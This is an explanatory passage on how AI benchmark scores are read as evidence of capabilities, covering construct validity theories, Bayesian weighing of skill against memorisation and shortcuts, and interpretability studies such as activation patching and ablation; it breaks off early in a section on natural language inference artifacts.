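# From benchmark scores to AI capabilities: how rival explanations of the same score are tested

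## What a benchmark score is evidence of

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers run a system on the set and report how much it got right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had paid for years of work on problems such as translation and object recognition, and then faced the question of whether any of it amounted to progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which researchers worked on concrete problems, built their models from public data, and had them scored on data the models had never seen.

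MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, is the simplest example of the method. A model has to identify a handwritten digit from a small grey image. Current models get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard the problem as solved. There is little dispute about what the score shows, because the benchmark task is nearly the same as the ability people claim for the model.

Large language models are trained on enormous quantities of text and will attempt almost any question that a user can put in words. Their developers test them on school mathematics, medical licensing questions and faulty computer code, and readers take the results as signs of something broader, such as reasoning or skill at software engineering. That broader ability is an inference from the score, and other processes can produce the same score.

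### From 90% to "it can reason"

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 90% on a mathematics benchmark and concludes that the model can reason mathematically. Each question in the benchmark is an item. The score is the number the benchmark produces under stated conditions, in this case the share of items graded correct. Mathematical reasoning is the construct, the property that the test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. A benchmark's construct validity can differ greatly from one claim to another.

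Many of the assumptions behind the claim concern the benchmark's items. First, the items have to represent mathematics as a whole, or a stated part of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers, where language models struggle. Second, the items have to test the construct and little else. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, acknowledges that the items require reading comprehension as well as logic, and its model was given a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. Finally, the items have to be new to the model. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items, answers or close copies in the training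 data, lets a model answer correctly from memory. Even when the items are new, a model can answer correctly without the ability under test by using a shortcut, meaning a cue in the items that gives away the answer.

The grading has to be sound as well. Most benchmarks rely at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only when the model's answer is identical to the one in the key. A model that writes "one half" where the key has 0.5 may be marked wrong, and a model that reaches the right number by a bad method still gets credit.

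Then there are the conditions of the test. The harness, which is the software around the model, fixes the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, and changes in any of these can move the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, write the point as a sum:

score on an item = ability on that item + shift from the wording + shift from the model's settings + shift from the context + random error

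Averaging over more items shrinks only the last term. The others are systematic, so if the same few people wrote every item in a benchmark in the same style, all its results can be off in the same direction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between having a capability (competence) and successfully displaying it (performance). The gap between them depends partly on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do.

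The last assumption is that the result generalises, which involves two steps that are often conflated. The first is from these items to more items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for this step: the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Under these conditions, the margin of error can be calculated with ordinary statistics. For example, a model that answers 450 of 500 items correctly has a score of 90%, with a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way at the 95% level. The second step is from items of that kind to the construct, which includes problems with different formats, wording and settings. A larger sample narrows the margin on the first step but doesn't help with the second.

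According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. The measurement alone implies very little. In this report, "measurement bridge" means those stated assumptions and the evidence behind them, and "rival generator" means any process other than the intended capability that could have produced the same score. Neither is an established term in the field.

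### How often benchmark authors defend the inference

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark builders handle these issues. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, none later than 2024, and found 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". They then used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen these against three relevance criteria, which left 522. On a sample of 50 papers that humans had also labelled, the screen had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 84%. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked the 522 by hand, kept 445, and coded how each one defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

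Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Among the examples the reviewers list, reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5%. Benchmarks often used items that were easy to obtain: 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone, with another 27.0% using it in part. For scoring, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used it alone. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests when they compared models, so readers of the other 84% cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance without doing the statistics themselves.

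Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its target. That figure is generous because it counts arguments that the tasks are realistic as well as stronger evidence. Only 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of a similar phenomenon, and 32.4% with a human baseline.

These numbers describe only what the papers state. A paper may present a good benchmark without justifying it, or give a poor justification. The coding was hard, and on the 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little. The corpus also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. The general finding that nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere between its definition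 and its claim does not depend on any single percentage.

Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K is directly relevant to the developer's announcement. They judge the benchmark a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math problems, though they think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores over time. They are more doubtful when people treat the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". The same score can therefore support a claim about grade-school math reasonably well while hardly supporting one about logical reasoning.

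### What "capable" means in a number

Better documentation would still not settle what it means to say that a model "can" do something. In a position paper in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already holds a theory of what capability is. They say AI evaluators mostly leave this theory unstated, and they want evaluators to state it first.

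The usual theory is the plain average. It corresponds to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model in which an observed score equals a true score plus random error, the error averages out to zero, and it has nothing to do with ability. Every item counts the same. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, replaces the average with a hidden ability θ:

P(correct on item i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

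Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and aᵢ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Two models with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates if one model's correct answers were on more discriminating items.

A cognitive diagnostic model replaces the single ability with a list of skills. The item 3 + 4 − 1, for example, needs addition and subtraction. In the strictest version, an AI model that has every required skill answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and one that lacks at least one skill can still be right with some "guess" probability, through luck or a shortcut. A fourth family arranges the skills in a network, where some depend on others.

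Jo and Wilson ran seven open-source language models on eight small tasks, each with many rewordings of its items, and analysed the same answers under all four theories. The analyses differed in places, and nothing in the answers showed which was right. The average and item response theory mostly gave the same ranking. One exception was a Qwen model that had equal accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a lower estimated ability on the sarcasm task because its items were easier. The two skill-based theories differed more, in their estimates of social reasoning. The models did badly on a film recommendation task, which the simpler theory could explain only by low social reasoning. The network version also included world knowledge as a skill, which could explain part of the poor performance, so its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

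The experiment is small and Jo and Wilson drew the skill maps themselves, so it shows only that the conclusion can depend on the theory. They address two objections. Some engineers use benchmarks as quick tools for choosing between versions of a system, and for them a rough average that tracks experience is enough. Others care only whether a score predicts what happens in use. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes but reply that people usually reuse the scores for claims about progress or safety, where the hidden assumptions matter. That seems right for the 90% announcement. A developer can pick the better of two checkpoints without a theory of mathematical reasoning, but needs one to tell the public that the model reasons. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they held fixed,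 and whether the conclusion holds under a different theory.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists had the same trouble with tests of people. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any claim about what it measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it measures academic aspiration. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If X measures aspiration, a threat to the student's money should not produce the same pattern of sweating as a threat to his grades. In further imaginary studies, X correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational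 aims, which makes aspiration look like a poor explanation.

In their view, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the laws and expected relations that tie it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Validating a test means checking whether its scores behave as the network predicts. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Successful predictions give only provisional support, and a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

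In a second account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a test, not of the test itself. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes Messick's version as the degree to which evidence and theory support the intended interpretation of the scores. Messick also counted the social consequences of using the scores as part of validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe Kane's procedure in four steps: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it is valid, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For the mathematics score, the last step might change "it can reason mathematically" to "it will solve most new grade-school word problems in English, given this prompt and a calculator".

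The third account comes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), which holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test results. Validation research should then study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. An example in the Stanford chapter shows the appeal of this account. A coding benchmark gives stable rankings and passes every check of internal consistency, but its items came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those whose training data included the site. Memorization causes the differences in score, so the benchmark fails as a measure of coding ability.

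For language models, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends the oldest of the three accounts. He argues that the causal account demands too much, because nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He doesn't think mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts, resolves this, because its successes are mostly narrow, such as mechanisms for facts about Paris, for the Golden Gate Bridge and for addition. He also objects to the stricter response of no longer calling benchmarks measures of capability, because it would discard vocabulary that helps people describe and predict what the models do. Equating a capability with the behaviour itself would abandon the causal claim, since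 doing well on one set of tasks does not cause doing well on another.

Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's approach tells evaluators how to justify a conclusion about reasoning but gives them little help in working out what reasoning is. A network does help with this, and he borrows one from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides general ability into broad capabilities and those into narrow tasks. In this theory, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, and it should correlate with working memory but have little to do with emotional intelligence. An evaluator would first build benchmarks for the narrow tasks, then combine them into a reasoning score and check whether the scores of many models show the expected pattern. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the benchmark or the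 theory would need revising. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, though he allows that a theory of human minds may not fit machines.

Freiesleben quotes two objections from Borsboom and his co-authors. One is that few psychological terms, if any, can get an unambiguous meaning from their place in a network. He answers that psychologists have had to work with thin networks because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to test the same models on another benchmark. His answer holds for the amount of data, but less so for the theory. The record in psychology is also discouraging. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have ever quantified validity in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended.

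The other objection is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben concedes that a good fit would not prove a causal structure. But he replies that any real causal structure would produce correlations, so a good fit is at least a necessary condition for one. Even where no such structure exists, he argues, the fit gives some justification for using the human vocabulary.

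The objection still applies when the question is which of two processes produced a score. The Stanford chapter works through four benchmark items, two for each of two abilities, whose scores all rise and fall together. One theory explains this with two separate but correlated abilities, and another with a single general ability behind all four items plus something specific to each pair. With suitable parameters, both theories imply the same correlations, so more of the same data cannot distinguish them. Memorization is a worse problem. If several mathematics benchmarks have circulated on the web, a model trained on more of the web may do better on all of them, and that agreement would look just like the convergence that the network predicts for reasoning.

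Freiesleben's worry about existence also matters less here than it first seems to. Recall is a fairly modest causal hypothesis. An evaluator can ask whether the score would fall if the answers had been missing from the training data, without deciding whether "reasoning" names a part of the machine. But ruling out memory does not establish what produced the score instead. A network of expectations helps with that question because it specifies what else a skilled model should be able to do. Freiesleben cites the view that the three accounts complement one another, and in the article with Zezulka he works with Kane's account.

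### Weighing one explanation against another

Whatever the account of validity, the comparison of two explanations follows a rule from elementary probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each explanation in the light of the evidence. Divide one by the other, and the probability of the evidence itself cancels out:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | capability) / P(evidence | rival)

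The prior odds are the odds before we see the evidence. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the capability explanation is true with its probability if the rival explanation is true. Evidence favours one explanation over the other only to the extent that it is more probable under that explanation.

Invented numbers illustrate how this applies to the developer's announcement. Suppose the model either has the skill or recalls the answers, with even odds before we see the score, and the benchmark has been public for years. The probability of a high score is 0.8 if the model has the skill, since it may still get the format wrong, and also 0.8 if it recalls the answers, since the training data may not have included them all. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds stay even, and the 90% score, though real, doesn't help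 us decide between the two explanations.

Now suppose the evaluator writes fresh items and the model scores high again, a result with probability 0.7 under skill and 0.05 under recall. The ratio is 14, so even odds become 14 to 1 for skill, or about 93%. A low score would have changed the odds less. It has probability 0.3 under skill and 0.95 under recall, so the odds would have dropped to roughly 1 to 3, or 24% for skill. These figures depend on how much the new items differ from the old ones. If half of them are similar enough for memory to help, and recall therefore gives a high score with probability 0.5, the same success yields odds of only 1.4 to 1 for skill, or 58%.

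The 93% assumes that skill and recall are the only possible explanations. Suppose instead that whenever a word problem says "altogether", adding every number in it gives the answer, and that similar keywords show how to solve the rest. If the person writing the new problems copies the style of the old ones, keywords included, a model that has learned only the keywords would do as well on the new set as on the old. With equal prior probabilities for the three explanations, the calculation is as follows.

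| Explanation | Prior | P(high public score) | P(high fresh score) | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Recall | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Shortcut | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 48% |

Recall is now unlikely, but the odds between skill and the shortcut have not changed. If the evaluator had given the shortcut a prior of only 10% and split the rest evenly between skill and recall, skill would end at 77% and the shortcut would still rise to 17%. Separating skill from the shortcut requires a discriminating test, an observation or intervention for which they predict different results. For example, the evaluator could add irrelevant numbers to the problems, or use "altogether" in a problem that calls for subtraction. If a high score on this test has probability 0.6 under skill and 0.05 under the shortcut, getting one multiplies the odds in favor of skill by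 12.

More items of the same sort can help rule out guessing, but not a shortcut that works on all of them as well as skill does. In the cognitive diagnostic model, suppose a skilled model slips on one item in ten and an unskilled one guesses among four options. One correct answer then favours skill over guessing by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6 to 1. Ten correct answers favour it by 3.6 to the tenth power, more than 360,000 to 1, provided that the guesses are independent. But if a shortcut works on all ten items and is right nine times in ten, each correct answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.9, or 1, so no number of correct answers changes the odds between skill and the shortcut.

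In real cases, no one knows these probabilities precisely, and writing them down is useful mainly for showing where two explanations predict the same thing. A model may also work out some items, remember others and guess the rest, and then the question is how much of the score each process accounts for. Cronbach and Meehl show how to bound such a share for a supposed test of creativity, assuming that creativity is independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance (the square of 0.40) is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that partly reflects creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

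### New items, other measures and interventions

Fresh items are the easiest further evidence to get, and they mainly help test whether a score reflects recall. They can come from exams held after the model's training ended, from a set the benchmark's makers kept private, or from a program that generates problems on demand. As the table above shows, they cannot test whether the score depends on something the new items share with the old ones.

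Independent measures of the same construct provide stronger evidence, because a shortcut in one benchmark is less likely to appear in another that different people built in a different format. If mathematical reasoning explains the 90%, the model should also do well at finding the mistake in a faulty proof. Convergent validity requires measures of the same construct to agree, and discriminant validity requires measures of different constructs to agree less. The multitrait-multimethod design tests both by measuring several constructs in several test formats. The Stanford chapter applies the idea to GSM8K, whose scores should track those on MATH, a set of competition problems, more closely than they track scores on commonsense questions. Scores may still agree because of a common cause other than the construct, such as web-wide contamination.

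In an intervention, the evaluator changes something and checks whether the score changes. The evaluator may change the input, for example by rewording the item, replacing the numbers, shuffling the answer options or removing the cue. If the mathematics stays the same, a skilled solver's score should barely change. But rewording can also make an item harder to read, so a drop of a few points may come from that or from a lack of skill. Evaluators therefore have to check that the altered items are still fair.

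Researchers can also test explanations of a score by changing the training. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a distinction about coaching from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen that applies almost unchanged to language models. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves his schoolwork, the higher score reflects a real change. If it raises only the test score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. With a language model, researchers can train one copy on material close to the benchmark, leave another copy alone, and compare the two on a different kind of mathematics. They can also remove suspect documents and train the model again, though this is expensive for a large model. Nobody can do the same with a child, who can't be raised a second time without a particular textbook. Stanford AIMS Lab treat such interventions as the natural way to test the causal claim in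 AI, but add that clean ones are rare. An ideal intervention would improve reasoning and hold everything else constant, but training seldom changes one thing at a time.

Researchers can also change the model's internals. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, which in one of their examples revealed that a navy aptitude test called on two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. With a neural network, researchers can read the activity of its components while it works on an item. They can also switch a component off, or overwrite its activity with values recorded on another item, and see whether the answer changes as an explanation predicts. For Borsboom and his co-authors this would be close to the ideal form of validation, because it traces how the attribute produces the score. It is also the hardest form to scale, and most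 of the mechanisms that researchers have traced so far belong to tasks much smaller than a mathematics exam.

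## Networks that score alike and compute differently

Small networks trained on a single task are useful for comparing explanations of a score. Experimenters can often work out what such a network computes, or they know how its training differed from another network's because they chose the difference themselves.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number. On a clock that number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way, with 59 in place of 12. One was a standard one-layer transformer, the design behind most language models, in which a mechanism called attention sets how much each part of the input contributes. In the other, they fixed attention so that both numbers always counted equally. Both networks reached 100% accuracy, so they would get the same score on a benchmark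 of modular sums.

Both networks represent each number as a point on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, each hour spans 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). Zhong and colleagues argue that the two networks then use these points differently.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum, 390°, points the same way as 30°, which is the position of 1. A network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use trigonometric identities that multiply the coordinates together, and attention can do the multiplying:

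cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, (0.25, 0.07), which is well inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The midpoint always lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double the angle. It can do this approximately by using absolute values, without multiplying the inputs. Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives 0.18, and the same subtraction on axes turned by 45° gives 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27°, so the nearest hour is 1.

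The algorithms agree on the answer but not on how strongly they favour it. A network gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Under Clock, the correct answer gets a logit of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 7 + 6. Under Pizza, it gets 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 7 + 6, because 7 and 6 are neighbours and their midpoint is close to the rim. Numbers opposite each other are the worst case because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 therefore have the same midpoint, although their answers are 8 and 10. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer on another.

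Zhong and colleagues defined two measures of these differences. Distance irrelevance runs from 0, where the correct answer's logit depends entirely on the gap between the two numbers, to 1, where the gap makes no difference. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the first number's representation and in the second's. They also deleted all but three circles from each network's representation of the numbers.

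| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Standard attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was kept at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

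In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the contrast. They examined the first-layer neurons tuned to a single circle in networks of both kinds that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both kinds, the neurons' activity formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of further networks, neither distance irrelevance nor gradient symmetricity always distinguished the two designs. They conclude that the Clock algorithm does not arise in practice, but their own statistical tests still show slight differences between the designs in the neurons' alignment and large ones in gradient symmetricity.

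An earlier paper from an overlapping group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), gave both designs a single abstract description. It is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several pieces of partial information about a number together identify it. Researchers have not settled on that description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions the unified account but still presents Clock and Pizza as alternative algorithms, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock.

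Whether two networks "compute differently" therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe the computation. But the two networks in the table behaved differently when circles were missing, and no one could have predicted that from their shared score of 100%.

### Database queries with and without the table

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) designed the training to make two networks compute differently. They took a small language model that had seen only short stories and trained two copies to turn English requests into SQL, the language of database queries. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the right query selects the column "website" from the table "backup". The request uses only synonyms for these names, which appear in the schema, the statement that lists a table and its columns. One copy saw the schema with every training example, and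 the other never saw one. A correct query could come from the intended capability, looking names up in the schema, or from remembered pairs, such as "url" with "website".

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The copy trained without schemas got 93.5% of the names right on test items without a schema, so it must have used patterns from its training. An evaluator who looked only at names would see a gap of less than six points between the two copies when each was tested as it was trained.

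To look inside, Habibi and colleagues used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt whose schema names the right column, say "price". Save the activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes at each word.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs only in having another word, such as "cost", in that place. Record how far the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one changes.
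3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer overwrite the activation at the changed word with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the original preference returns, and repeat for every layer.

If the model looks names up, its preference should shift in step 2 and return in step 3. If it relies on remembered pairs, corrupting the schema should barely change its preference, leaving little to restore. A preference that doesn't shift at all is therefore evidence against lookup. If the preference does shift but no single layer can reverse it, that counts only against the idea that the lookup happens in one place.

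Habibi and colleagues ran 100 such pairs. A copy passed on a pair if the preference shifted by more than 0.4 logits, patching one layer restored at least 90% of the shift, and the layers that worked for that pair included the one that worked most often across all pairs. The copy trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs and the other copy on 59. They conclude that inspection separates the copies better than accuracy does.

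The results support a weaker conclusion. The copy that had never seen a schema in training passed 59% of the time, against 76% for the other, so a pass on one pair favours lookup by only about 1.3 to 1. On two of the five types of corruption, the copies' pass rates were only five points apart, at 75% and 70%. The overall gap of 17 points is much larger than the gap in names, but smaller than the 22-point gap already found in whole-query accuracy. Withholding the schema at test separated the copies far more sharply, at 72.1% against zero.

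The patching test also has a design weakness, because its two prompts differ in only one word. Restoring that word's activation in an early layer, before its influence has spread, automatically comes close to undoing the corruption. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the schema-trained copy's passes, so the second and third conditions may add little to the first.

The first condition reflects a real difference between the copies. Corruption moved the schema-trained copy's preference by 1.88 logits on average and the other's by 0.65, a difference of 1.23, although the paper's table puts the overall difference at 0.93. Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds, and a lead of 10 to 20 points remained. They say that choosing thresholds properly will require tasks whose mechanism is already known.

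### Removing parts of a model

Ablation is the simpler intervention. The researcher runs the model on an item, sets the activity of chosen components to zero, runs the item again and compares the answers. As a control, the researcher does the same with an equal number of randomly chosen components. If the chosen components perform the computation an explanation attributes to them, performance should fall on items that require that computation and stay about the same on other items. If performance doesn't fall, that counts against the explanation, though not conclusively, because other components sometimes compensate for the ones removed.

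A fall in performance when neurons are removed can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons with large effects. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This random control did not show whether the 12 neurons stored facts about particular capitals. When Yavuz overwrote them with the values they took on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activity on every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model depended on, with no sign that the signal was specific to any capital.

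Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, applied ablation to the benchmarks themselves. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of stored facts, and had another model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten experts who saw a sample matched the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time. For each ability, Kim and colleagues estimated which of a model's weights mattered most to those questions. They then set the top 1.024% to zero, counting only weights in the layers that process each word position separately, and reran ten well-known benchmarks. The Ability Impact Score is the share of above-chance performance that the model loses:

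impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance score)

This comes close to the test that the causal account of validity requires. Kim and colleagues found that every benchmark drew on several abilities and that the benchmarks' labels did not reliably show which ones. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, depended most on stored knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage relate, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on temporal and commonsense reasoning than on deduction, and removing some abilities raised its score by a point or two. Two coding benchmarks drew on the widest range of abilities. These ability profiles came mainly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their average similarity across three models was 0.64, where 1 means identical.

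Those conclusions hold only if each ablation removes one ability and leaves the rest intact, and some of the paper's own figures give reason to doubt that. Removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowered the model's score on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the same removal lowered an already low score from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. It seems more likely that the ablation did some general damage, and that recall of obscure facts is easily disturbed, than that factual questions depend on quantitative reasoning six times as much as mathematics problems do.

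Kim and colleagues validated the method by having experts check the questions and by showing that ablating every type of weight ruins the model's fluency. Neither check rules out milder general damage. Removing the same number of weights at random would help test for this, but Yavuz's result suggests that even this may not be enough. The profiles are better evidence that benchmarks mix abilities than of the exact proportions.

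### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. One behaviour can have several circuits, although researchers often write as if it had only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could support several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the intervention tests perfectly.

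Yavuz found something similar in language models of one to two billion parameters. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but finding it requires identifying the main character, Simba. When Yavuz patched 12 selected neurons with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the models' answer switched from Scar to Simba. Across three models and various two-step questions, patching made the model prefer the intermediate name in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

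Méloux and colleagues suggest holding an explanation to several complementary criteria instead of one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look for a description general enough to cover all the variants, as they do for modular addition. Someone interpreting a benchmark also doesn't need a unique circuit. If every circuit that fits a query-writing model passes information from the schema to the answer, it hardly matters which neurons carry it.

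The finding about algorithms is harder to answer, because if two algorithms fit equally well, one could be the capability and the other its rival. The evaluator then needs a test that distinguishes them, just as when two explanations fit the same score.

### From addition to reasoning

Habibi and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks with a definite procedure to check for, such as modular addition and schema lookup. There is no agreed list of the operations that make up reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the earlier steps found. They argue that because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it cannot in general carry out such a search in one pass through them and needs to write down intermediate steps. On their definition, a circuit traced within a single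 pass could be at most one step of reasoning.

They would instead have evaluators judge whether the written steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness again depends on the process behind the output, so interventions are still needed when a model writes out its steps.

Some narrow mechanisms also work outside the task on which researchers first found them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is evidence of a general skill at addition, which is much narrower than mathematical reasoning.

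Narrow tests are more useful for refuting a broad claim than for confirming one. If a test shows that a model doesn't use the schema, the model can't be working out its queries from it, however high its score. But a model that uses the schema for the simplest queries, which select one column from one table, may still fail when a request needs several tables combined.

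## Sentence inference: shortcuts or memorised items

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the premise means the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" if it means the hypothesis must be false, and "neutral" if it leaves the matter open. One premise in SNLI, an early large benchmark for the task, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. This entails that there are at least three people on the dock, contradicts the hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of her sticks, and leaves open whether she is selling them to help provide for her family.

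*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced a more varied benchmark, MNLI, whose 433,000 pairs cover ten kinds of English, from telephone calls to travel guides. Williams, Nangia and Bowman argued that the only hard problem a system must solve to succeed at the task is extracting the meaning of sentences. To do that, a model would have to handle words like "all" and "some", pronouns, tense and belief. For years researchers treated scores on such benchmarks as a measure of how well a model understood language.

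### Answering without the premise

The premises in MNLI came from existing texts, and paid workers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, such as saying that a woman is not taking money, and neutral sentences by adding a purpose, such as providing for a family.

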